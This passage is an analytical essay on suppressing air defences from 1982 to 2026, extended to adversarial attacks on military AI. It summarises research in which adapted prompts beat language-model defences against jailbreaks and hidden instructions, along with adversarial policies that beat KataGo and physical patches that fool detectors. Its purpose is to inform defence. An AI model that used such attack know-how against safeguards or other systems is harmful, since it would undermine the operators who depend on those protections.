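Iran had also tried to build its own suppression force. In *Suppression of Enemy Air Defense (SEAD) in Iran's Defense Doctrine*, Atashjameh describes how Iran, whose air force never recovered from the 1979 revolution and the war with Iraq, turned to drones and to ballistic missiles that home on radars. He calls the results in June 2025 sobering. By FPRI's count, Iran fired about 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, and only 50 to 60 are known to have hit the ground there. Launching large numbers of drones and missiles is only one part of the method, and it seems to achieve little without good intelligence and aircraft to exploit the confusion.

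### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. Iran had more warning this time, since the Americans had spent weeks gathering one of the largest air and naval forces of the century in the region. At first, the result was much the same. Janes reported that Israel declared air superiority over Tehran on 1 March, and The Cipher Brief's *Iran Exposed a New Reality for U.S. Air Power* says Iran's air defences fell in four days. The attackers first used cyber, space and electronic warfare systems to blind and deceive the defences, then attacked radars and missiles.

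Drones again provided surveillance for the attack. The FPRI study of drones examined more than 35 videos released by the American military and found that they showed the destruction of at least three radars, many missile launchers and two of the Iranian jammers meant to keep drones away. One of the destroyed systems was a Raad-1, which fires an Iranian copy of the SA-6 missile. As in 2020, the videos show only successes.

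At the ceasefire on 8 April, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Dan Caine, said that American forces had struck more than 1,500 air defence targets and destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defence systems. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, went further, saying "we own their skies". Both statements appear in the US Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026).

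The losses suggest more limited control. In the weeks after an F-35 came home damaged on 19 March, a commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine counted no confirmed loss of a manned combat aircraft to Iranian air defences. Task & Purpose later counted an F-15E fighter, an A-10 attack aircraft and 45 MQ-9 drones shot down. Two manned aircraft are very few for a campaign of nearly 19,000 sorties. The drone losses were more serious, because the drones were doing much of the searching.

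Ifri's *Fury from the Skies*, an English summary of the study by Noël and Tenenbaum, concludes that the attackers could not gain complete control of the air, even though two earlier rounds of strikes had weakened Iran's defences. They had what it calls conditional superiority, which held only at some altitudes and only while they kept suppressing the defences. Short-range and heat-seeking missiles made low flying dangerous. The War Zone's *The Misconception That Air Supremacy Has Been Achieved Over Iran* had warned of this during the war. Mobile launchers can hide almost anywhere and outlast the fixed sites, and those that aim by camera or heat give pilots little warning.

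The contest continued after the ceasefire. Israel said in June that dozens of its fighters had struck Iran's strategic air defences (Iran Herald's *Israeli jets obliterate strategic Iranian air defence systems in extensive aerial assault* (2026)). In July an American official spoke of new strikes on defence and surveillance systems (Israel National News' *US official* (2026)). Iran evidently still had defences worth attacking, whether they had survived or were new. Its army claimed that month that it had repaired or replaced damaged systems very quickly throughout the war (Press TV's *Iran’s indigenous air defense systems rapidly replaced during war* (2026)). In August the head of its air defence force, Alireza Elhami, said Iran would build more of the systems that had worked and change its tactics (Press TV's *Iran to expand successful air defense systems, revise tactics* (2026)). Press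 TV is Iranian state television and was unlikely to report the opposite, but the repeated strikes make some recovery believable.

Between April 2024 and July 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iranian air defences on at least six occasions. The attackers won each of the larger rounds but repeatedly had to attack again.

### What separates collapse from survival

| Case | Attacker's preparation | Drones, decoys and jamming | Defender's movement and emission control | Result |
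|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekaa, 1982 | More than a year studying the batteries | Decoys, camera drones, timed jamming | Most batteries fixed, radars often on | 13 to 19 of 19 batteries destroyed, no aircraft lost |
| Iraq, 1991 | Years of recording Soviet-type radars, five months in the region | 37 decoy drones on the first night | Crews searched for the decoys with radar | Radar-guided defences collapsed, low flying stayed dangerous |
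| Serbia, 1999 | Experience against a similar network in Iraq | Jamming, towed decoys, 743 HARMs | Frequent moves, radars mostly off | Many batteries survived, two aircraft lost to missiles |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Purchase of Turkish and Israeli drones | Armed drones, reportedly old aircraft as decoys | Poorly documented | Drones destroyed several systems, total share uncertain |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Long target lists, partly out of date | Jamming, soon cut back | Moves just before the attack, "blinking" radars | Over 75% of sites struck, about 90% of mobile systems survived |
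| Iran, 2025 | S-300 training since 2007, strikes in 2024 | Drones from Israel and from inside Iran | Little effective dispersal | Israel claims 70 systems, lost ten drones and no manned aircraft |
| Iran, 2026 | Three earlier rounds of strikes | Armed drones, cyber and electronic attack | Mobile and heat-seeking systems lasted longest | US claims 80% of systems, lost two manned aircraft and 45 drones |

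Knowing about the method does not explain who survived, since Serbia and Iran both knew about it and only Serbia survived. Surprise explains a little more. It clearly helped Israel in 2025, and the American warnings clearly helped Ukraine. But Iraq had months of notice and Iran had weeks in 2026, and both countries' defences collapsed.

Good equipment does not seem to be decisive either. The SA-6 did terribly in 1982, but many SA-6 vehicles survived a much larger attack in 1999. Serbia and Iraq are the most useful comparison in the table, because the attacker and its main anti-radiation missile were largely the same, and the defenders' missiles were of similar age and origin. The biggest difference was how the crews behaved. But vehicles are also easier to hide in wooded hills than in a desert, and the coalition in 1991 had far more aircraft than NATO used at first over Serbia.

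Movement and radar discipline therefore look like the best explanation, and each works much better with the other. Drones that stay overhead all day have probably made movement less useful than it was in 1999, as the experience of the Iranian units on the road to Tehran suggests.

The attacker's skill also matters, and it is hard to separate from the defender's. Ukraine and Serbia both saved their batteries, but Ukraine also drove the attackers out, while NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days. Ukrainian crews may have been better, and they had fighters and more flexible launchers, but they also faced pilots who flew alone and a staff that did not check whether its strikes had worked. Against NATO, they might have had to hide as the Serbs did.

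Seven operations are too few to separate the effects of five or six causes. They are also the famous ones, and operations become famous because something dramatic happened. The table omits attacks that planners called off because they expected them to fail, so it is not a sound basis for calculating a success rate. Israel or the United States led the attack in five of the seven, so the results may reflect two very capable air forces more than the method.

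Iraq and Iran are counterexamples to the strong claim that the method always stops working once it is known. They do not refute the weaker claim that a defender who knows the method, and has the discipline to act on that knowledge, can make it take longer, require more resources and achieve less.

### What can be reused and what goes stale

The former commanders in 1982 treated the Israeli method as a single secret, but its parts age at very different speeds.

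Of the intelligence gathered before an attack, the positions of mobile batteries go out of date first. If a random fifth of the batteries moved to new sites each week, about 41 per cent of a list of their positions would still be right after four weeks, and almost none after half a year. Russia used an outdated list in 2022. Israel avoided this problem by watching its targets continuously from November 2024, when it drew up its list, until it attacked in June 2025.

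Recordings of an individual radar last longer. Knowledge of a type of radar can last for decades and be used against anyone who buys it. NATO used what it learned about Soviet radars in Germany in Iraq. CAPSS (2026), an Indian institute for aerospace studies, says that American experience with Ukraine's S-300s helped the United States work out how to stay out of reach of the same system in Iran. A country that buys a popular missile system therefore risks other owners showing it to the enemy.

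Iran's home-made systems were harder for Israel to plan against than its Russian ones because they were less familiar. JINSA reports that Israeli planners had studied and fought the Russian systems but were unsure how many of the Iranian ones worked. Some had no radar and tracked aircraft by camera. Israel had to develop new tactics against them from what it learned during operations. Those tactics succeeded, but Israel's old recordings were less useful against the unfamiliar systems, even if these were no better than their Russian equivalents.

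The general method has lasted longest. For more than 40 years, attackers have found, provoked, blinded and destroyed radars, changing the equipment each time. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the method's reusability is high, though that of a particular trick may be close to zero. CSIS makes a similar distinction about the drones that Israeli agents launched inside Iran. Other countries can copy the idea, and defenders everywhere now have to guard against it, but each such attack uses up the network of agents and hiding places behind it, so Israel would have to build another before repeating it.

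## What the case suggests for attacks on military AI

Military AI means machine-learning systems that detect, identify or track targets or advise commanders. An enemy may be able to fool such a system, much as Israel fooled the Syrian radar crews. Small, deliberate changes to an image or a sound can make a model misidentify it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In one well-known experiment, a vision model classified a patterned 3D-printed turtle as a rifle.

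A state that found such a weakness in secret might defeat an opponent's military AI in one blow. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The attacker can observe how the system responds.
2. The attacker can build a faithful surrogate model, a stand-in for the enemy's model on which to develop and test an attack.
3. The surrogate reveals a failure that many of the opponent's units share.
4. The attacker can keep the failure secret until the stakes are high.
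5. The attacker can exploit it before the opponent repairs it.

In 2022 Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, compared military AI with the radio and radar contest of the Second World War. They concluded that a side gained by being quick to notice that the enemy had defeated one of its devices, withdraw the device and issue a replacement. They do not discuss 1982, so the comparison with the Bekaa in this table extends their argument and is not a published finding.

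| What the attacker needs | Israel in 1982 | An attack on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Drones provoked the radars and receivers recorded them | Many trials on the system or a captured copy |
| A stand-in | Dummy SA-6 batteries in the Negev | A surrogate model |
| A shared failure | One radar vehicle behind every SA-6 battery's missiles | The same model in every unit |
| Secrecy | Decoys and jamming saved for the attack | No use of the weakness in minor clashes |
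| Speed | Two hours, with a ceasefire 46 hours after the start | An attack that ends before an update arrives |

All five conditions held in 1982, largely because Israel had worked for years to make them hold. An attacker facing a new system cannot assume they will. If each condition independently had a 70 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in six.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

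One of the best-documented contests over a single AI system involves KataGo, a free program published in 2019 that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could give it any position and record its response as often as they liked, but they did not use its internal settings.

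Their first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against ending the game early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a different trick, which was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo usually put its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before it lost the ring. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

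Both attackers play Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat them. They beat Go programs by provoking mistakes that a human would avoid. The decoys in the Bekaa also provoked mistakes, though they were useless as bombers.

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games, 0.08 per cent, from positions that showed the ring trick. By May 2023 the old attacker could no longer win, but after more training the attacker won almost half its games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. They also built a Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the old type.

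| Defence | Old attackers' wins | New or retrained attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against ending the game early | 0 of 1,000 games, no look-ahead | 95.7%, with 4,096 search steps per move |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games, 32 steps | 47%, 4,096 steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42%, 65,536 steps |
| Different type of network | 2.5%, 512 steps | 78%, 65,536 steps |

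KataGo is harder to beat when it searches more, so the high step counts in the last column make the attackers' results more impressive. By May 2024 KataGo had received more than twice as much training on ring positions as it had a year earlier, but a retrained attacker still won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 steps.

Each defence worked well against the attack it was built for and usually required few resources. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But the defenders never eliminated the ring weakness, and the last attacker in that experiment used about a quarter of the computing that had gone into its opponent.

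Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues, however, expected Go to be unusually easy to defend, because the programs are so strong and an attacker can only make legal moves. If Tseng and colleagues are right, military systems should be harder to protect than KataGo. But a military attacker would rarely have an unchanging copy of the target to practise on.

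### Attackers who adapt

A system that advises commanders may well be a language model, and attackers and defenders of language models have already had similar contests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers, and others to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in a document by a stranger. For most of the defences, earlier tests had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

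The original tests had mostly reused fixed lists of known attacks. One defence, which trained the model to resist hidden instructions, let through 2 per cent of attacks from such a list and 96 per cent of adapted ones. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people beat every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, as a group they succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

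Two of the defences relied on keeping information secret from the attacker. Secrecy helped one of them, but not nearly enough, since attacks still succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, compared with 95 per cent when the attacker knew it fully.

These rates are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, in many tests, feedback from the target, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. An enemy with one attempt and no feedback would do worse. But their general point, that a defence must withstand attackers who have studied it, also applies to Syria in 1982.

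*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports similar results from tests in which AI agents took turns revising attacks and defences for a humanoid robot. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks disrupted the robot's mission. When a defence faced attacks that had worked before, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 tests. Another 30 tests used attacks that had failed against the undefended robot, yet the defended robot failed in 16 of them. Some defences may have interfered with the robot during attacks, although they caused no failures when there was no attack.

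### Seeing the system and copying it

Israel could study Syrian radars from a distance because radars must transmit. A model that examines aerial photographs emits no comparable signal. Its output may appear only on a screen in a command post, and an enemy sees at most what people or weapons do next. This is a serious objection to the argument, because the attackers of KataGo and the language models worked mostly from their targets' responses.

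The objection is weaker if the attacker can get a copy. An enemy might capture a drone, buy an exported version or find that the defender had adapted a public model. Missile systems have the same problem. American experience with Ukraine's S-300s, for example, helped the United States against Iran's. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one.

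Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge. They trained a simple model that classified 73 per cent of small test images correctly. An attack based on full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who guessed the design wrongly and gathered separate training images still cut it to 18 per cent, so full knowledge lowered accuracy by only ten more percentage points. But the test images were very uniform, and the researchers suspect that this made the model easy to imitate. The attacker could also alter every pixel, which is impossible with a real vehicle.

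Attacks transfer between models much less often in harder tests. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, built 60 models that detect faked images of faces. They developed attacks on each model and tried them on all the others, which gave 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target. On average, the attacks fooled the target 7 per cent of the time with one method and 20 per cent with another.

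The researchers then counted an image as a success if any version of it, from any of many surrogates, fooled the target. The success rate rose to 64 per cent, even though they left out surrogates with the target's exact network type or its full set of fake training images. Someone who can submit many versions of a fake picture, and needs only one to pass, could do about that well. A tank crew can use only one paint scheme at a time and has to choose it in advance, so the average success rates are a better guide to its chances.

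Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker's surrogate model resembled the target. With one method, using the target's exact network type raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points. With the other, shared initial training raised it by about 21 points and shared training data by about 19. A military that starts from popular public models and data may therefore make an attacker's surrogates much more effective.

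Other work suggests caution about high success rates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that a common testing method can overestimate how well attacks carry over. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) finds that attacks developed on surrogates can work remarkably well but are not guaranteed to succeed. This uncertainty matters to a commander planning a single strike. Ivry could send another drone to check whether a battery was where he expected, but an attacker who tests an altered image on the real system risks revealing the method.

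### The same failure in many units

Software makes it more plausible than in 1982 that many systems will fail in the same way. Syrian radars of the same type differed enough for Israel to tell them apart, and their crews could behave differently. Copies of an AI model are identical unless someone changes them, so an input that fools one will normally fool any other that receives it.

Different models can also share a weakness. The ring attacker had trained only against KataGo, and it won 6.1 per cent of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the technique from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other people then beat several more Go programs with the same technique. The general idea transferred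 better than the exact attack, which is roughly what happened to the Israeli method after 1982.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs share the weakness because they all learned by playing against themselves. If so, buying models from two suppliers may give little protection when both suppliers train them the same way.

However, identical models receive different inputs in the field, because two drones film a vehicle from different heights and angles and in different light. A failure that every copy shares in the laboratory may affect only some of them there.

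### From the laboratory to the field

Zhang and colleagues used a Jeep and a camera drone to test printed patterns designed to confuse a vision model. They assumed the attacker knew the model completely. When they added the patterns to images by computer, detection fell almost to zero in all three models tested. In the physical tests, the patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve them. They estimate that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft might take a pattern the size of a football field.

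A newer test was somewhat more favourable to the attacker. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patterns and filmed cars from about 40 and 60 metres. In computer tests, a pattern laid around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 per cent. Outdoors, a pattern on the roof worked better. It cut confidence by 66 to 80 per cent on a side street, and in a car park by 79 per cent in shade but only 49 or 25 per cent in sunlight. An attacker who relied on the computer tests would have chosen the wrong layout, and even the right one would have depended on the light.

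These attackers also had full knowledge of the detector, which was an old design. On a standard score for finding and locating objects, the detector got 56 per cent on unaltered images, 20 per cent with a random pattern on the roof, and 6 and 4 per cent with two specially designed patterns. Most of the drop therefore came from covering the roof, whatever the pattern. The design had more effect on the detector's confidence, which fell by 29 per cent with the random pattern and by 73 and 54 per cent with the designed ones.

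Ordinary methods did even better in a test on sound by Zhang and colleagues, whose model identified speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time. An attack designed for AI, which needed full knowledge of a model, reduced this to 70 per cent, while crudely degrading the audio reduced it to 32 per cent. They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies, because cheaper and more practical methods often exist.

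This conclusion is reasonable for hiding a vehicle from a camera, but it leaves out decoys, the tactic that mattered most in the Bekaa. Zhang and colleagues mention that an enemy could use decoys to cause many false alarms and overwhelm the people who check them, but they left this for later research. An attacker does not need a perfect disguise if enough false targets make the defender waste missiles or switch the AI off.

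*Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), says that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full access to the AI, so the operational risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". To test these risks, DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) aims to build a team that attacks American military AI under realistic conditions.

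The programme's test systems are a self-driving ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the team will receive different amounts of information about these systems, to show how much access matters. The team must also consider effects on several sensors. These tests are directly relevant to the argument's premises about observation and surrogates.

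SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is especially concerned about combinations of different attacks. He told DARPA that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could use them to cause real harm on the battlefield. Israel's success in the Bekaa depended on such a combination.

### Other sensors and people

A pattern that fools a camera will not normally fool a radar or a radio receiver. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of sensor, which they believe would force an attacker to deceive all of them at once.

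Their own case study shows how this can fail. In March 2018 a test car that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds the software reclassified her at least six times. After each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. The car had enough sensors and nobody was trying to deceive it, but the software combined the sensor data badly.

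People can also catch errors, but only in what they see. Zhang and colleagues imagine an army with far more images than its analysts can view, so an AI searches them and people check what it finds. This catches false alarms but does little against an attack that hides a target, because nobody looks at an image in which the AI found nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a very good disguise would fail against video. If it fooled the model in 99 per cent of frames, the model would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but consecutive frames look almost the same, so a disguise that works in one will probably work in the next. A moving camera makes detection more likely because it keeps changing the view.

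### Keeping the secret and beating the repair

KataGo's weaknesses apparently went unexploited for about three years, although many people used and studied the program. A secret flaw in a military model, which fewer people can examine, might last at least as long.

On the other hand, the defender may remove a flaw without knowing about it. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later ones. But in tests on driving models, *Beyond Crash* (2026) found that an attack carried over to a model with a different design and to a version with further training, and worked about as well as when the attacker knew the model's internal settings. An attacker who waits for a bigger occasion therefore cannot be sure whether a weakness will survive an ordinary update. In the timing model's terms, the attacker does not know the method's persistence.

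The defender's ability to update software quickly is a good reason to doubt that a long campaign can rely on one flaw. Zhang and colleagues showed this with radar images. Metal reflectors cut their model's score from 57 to 32 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 56. They conclude that an attack "can only be used once" if the defender discovers it. The KataGo results suggest that this is true of the exact attack, but that variations on it can still work.

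However, an attack that wins in a single blow has to work only once. Zhang and colleagues estimate that installing an update takes hours, developing one takes days to weeks, and training people in new procedures takes weeks. The time needed to notice the attack varies most, partly because the defender may not realise that anything is missing. In June 1982, a defender who noticed at once and developed a repair in two days would still have been too late. Fast software updates therefore shorten each round of countermeasures, but probably not enough to save a defender whose campaign ends within two days.

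### Limiting what an enemy can try

To prevent a single decisive blow, a defender only has to make one of the five premises false. Zhang and colleagues advise protecting a model's internal settings and training data, although in their experiment full knowledge gave the attacker only a small advantage. Denying the enemy repeated trials is probably more important, since the attackers of KataGo improved by playing against it. This means limiting how often outsiders can query a system and assuming that the enemy can learn from any captured or exported unit.

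It also helps to hide whether a model is protected. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tried nine attacks on 181 image models, some of them trained or built to resist attack. Against unprotected models, attacks from unprotected surrogates did more damage than attacks from protected ones, by 25 to 49 percentage points. Against protected models, protected surrogates did slightly better. An attacker who knows only whether the target is protected can therefore choose a better surrogate. The smaller difference against protected models suggests that secrecy helps less when a model is already well protected.

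Secrecy also makes weaknesses harder to find and fix. Outsiders found KataGo's weakness and told its developer, who could then work on it. A military that lets nobody test its models may leave only its enemies looking for weaknesses, which is one argument for an internal team like the one SABER is meant to create.

### Varying the models

A defender can also make sure that its units do not all fail in the same way. Air defence networks already do something similar. The US Air Force Academy lesson *Operational Risk Management in Integrated Air Defense Systems and Operational Cyber* explains that using radars on several frequency bands protects a network against any single technique that would defeat them all. In the electronic warfare journal JED (2026), the specialist Karen Haigh recommends using diverse data to protect a model against enemies who try to manipulate it.

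Using different models can lower the risk that every unit fails without necessarily lowering the average number that fail, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of fooling any given model. If every unit uses the same model, there is a 60 per cent chance that they all fail. If the units are split equally among three models that fail independently, that chance drops to about 22 per cent, but the chance that none fails also drops, from 40 per cent to about 6 per cent. In both cases, the attack fools 60 per cent of the units on average.

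Variety therefore protects against collapse but not against losses. This can be worthwhile for a defender, because a few working batteries in the Bekaa would have made it dangerous for Israeli aircraft to fly freely. But Mamede and colleagues found that models with the same training data or design tend to fail together, so three versions of one product would give much less protection than the example suggests. Each additional model also needs its own testing and maintenance.

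### Holding versions back

Radar operators can also spoil an enemy's preparation by leaving some settings, called wartime reserve modes, unused in peacetime so that nobody can record them. Syrian crews did nearly the opposite in the year before the attack. Rohde & Schwarz, a German electronics company, explains in a sponsored article that wartime reserve modes can defeat systems that rely on a fixed library of known signals.

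The closest AI counterpart to wartime modes is the use of "shelved models", as Zhang and colleagues call them, though they do not make the comparison themselves. The defender divides its training data, trains a separate model on each part and uses only one. If an enemy seems to have stolen that model, the defender replaces it with one of the others, and the enemy's detailed knowledge of the first becomes much less useful.

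But each model learns from less data. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained on all the data still classified 18 per cent of images correctly under attack from someone without inside knowledge. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, managed only 10 to 12 per cent. The researchers therefore think that shelving usually does more harm than good, unless theft is likely. A defender could instead give the reserve model a different design and train it on all the data, but the two models would probably share more weaknesses.

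A reserve model also needs realistic practice, and each exercise gives the enemy a chance to observe it. Radar crews face the same dilemma over emission control. New signals may also not surprise an enemy for as long as they used to. Thales (2026), a French defence company, says that AI can help identify signals missing from a library of known signals. Thales sells electronic warfare systems, so it has reason to be optimistic, but if it is right, AI could make wartime reserve modes less valuable.

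### Working without the AI

If all this fails, the defender needs a way to continue without the model. The SA-6 crews' optical sights were a poor fallback. A better one would not depend on the same sensor as the model, and people would practise using it.

They also have to notice that they need it. Haigh recommends continuously checking whether a system's actions are having the intended effect, and says militaries have historically been slow to do this. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for patterns in the AI's failures. Analysts could also check a random sample of the images in which the AI found nothing, since an attack that hides targets would show up there.

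The number of analysts limits how much they can cover when they fall back on searching images themselves. Suppose an AI system searches 10,000 images an hour and the analysts can view 500. If they stop trusting the AI, they can cover only 5 per cent of the images, so the attacker gains a great deal even though the fallback works. The analysts can reduce the damage by deciding beforehand which roads, bridges and airfields to watch first.
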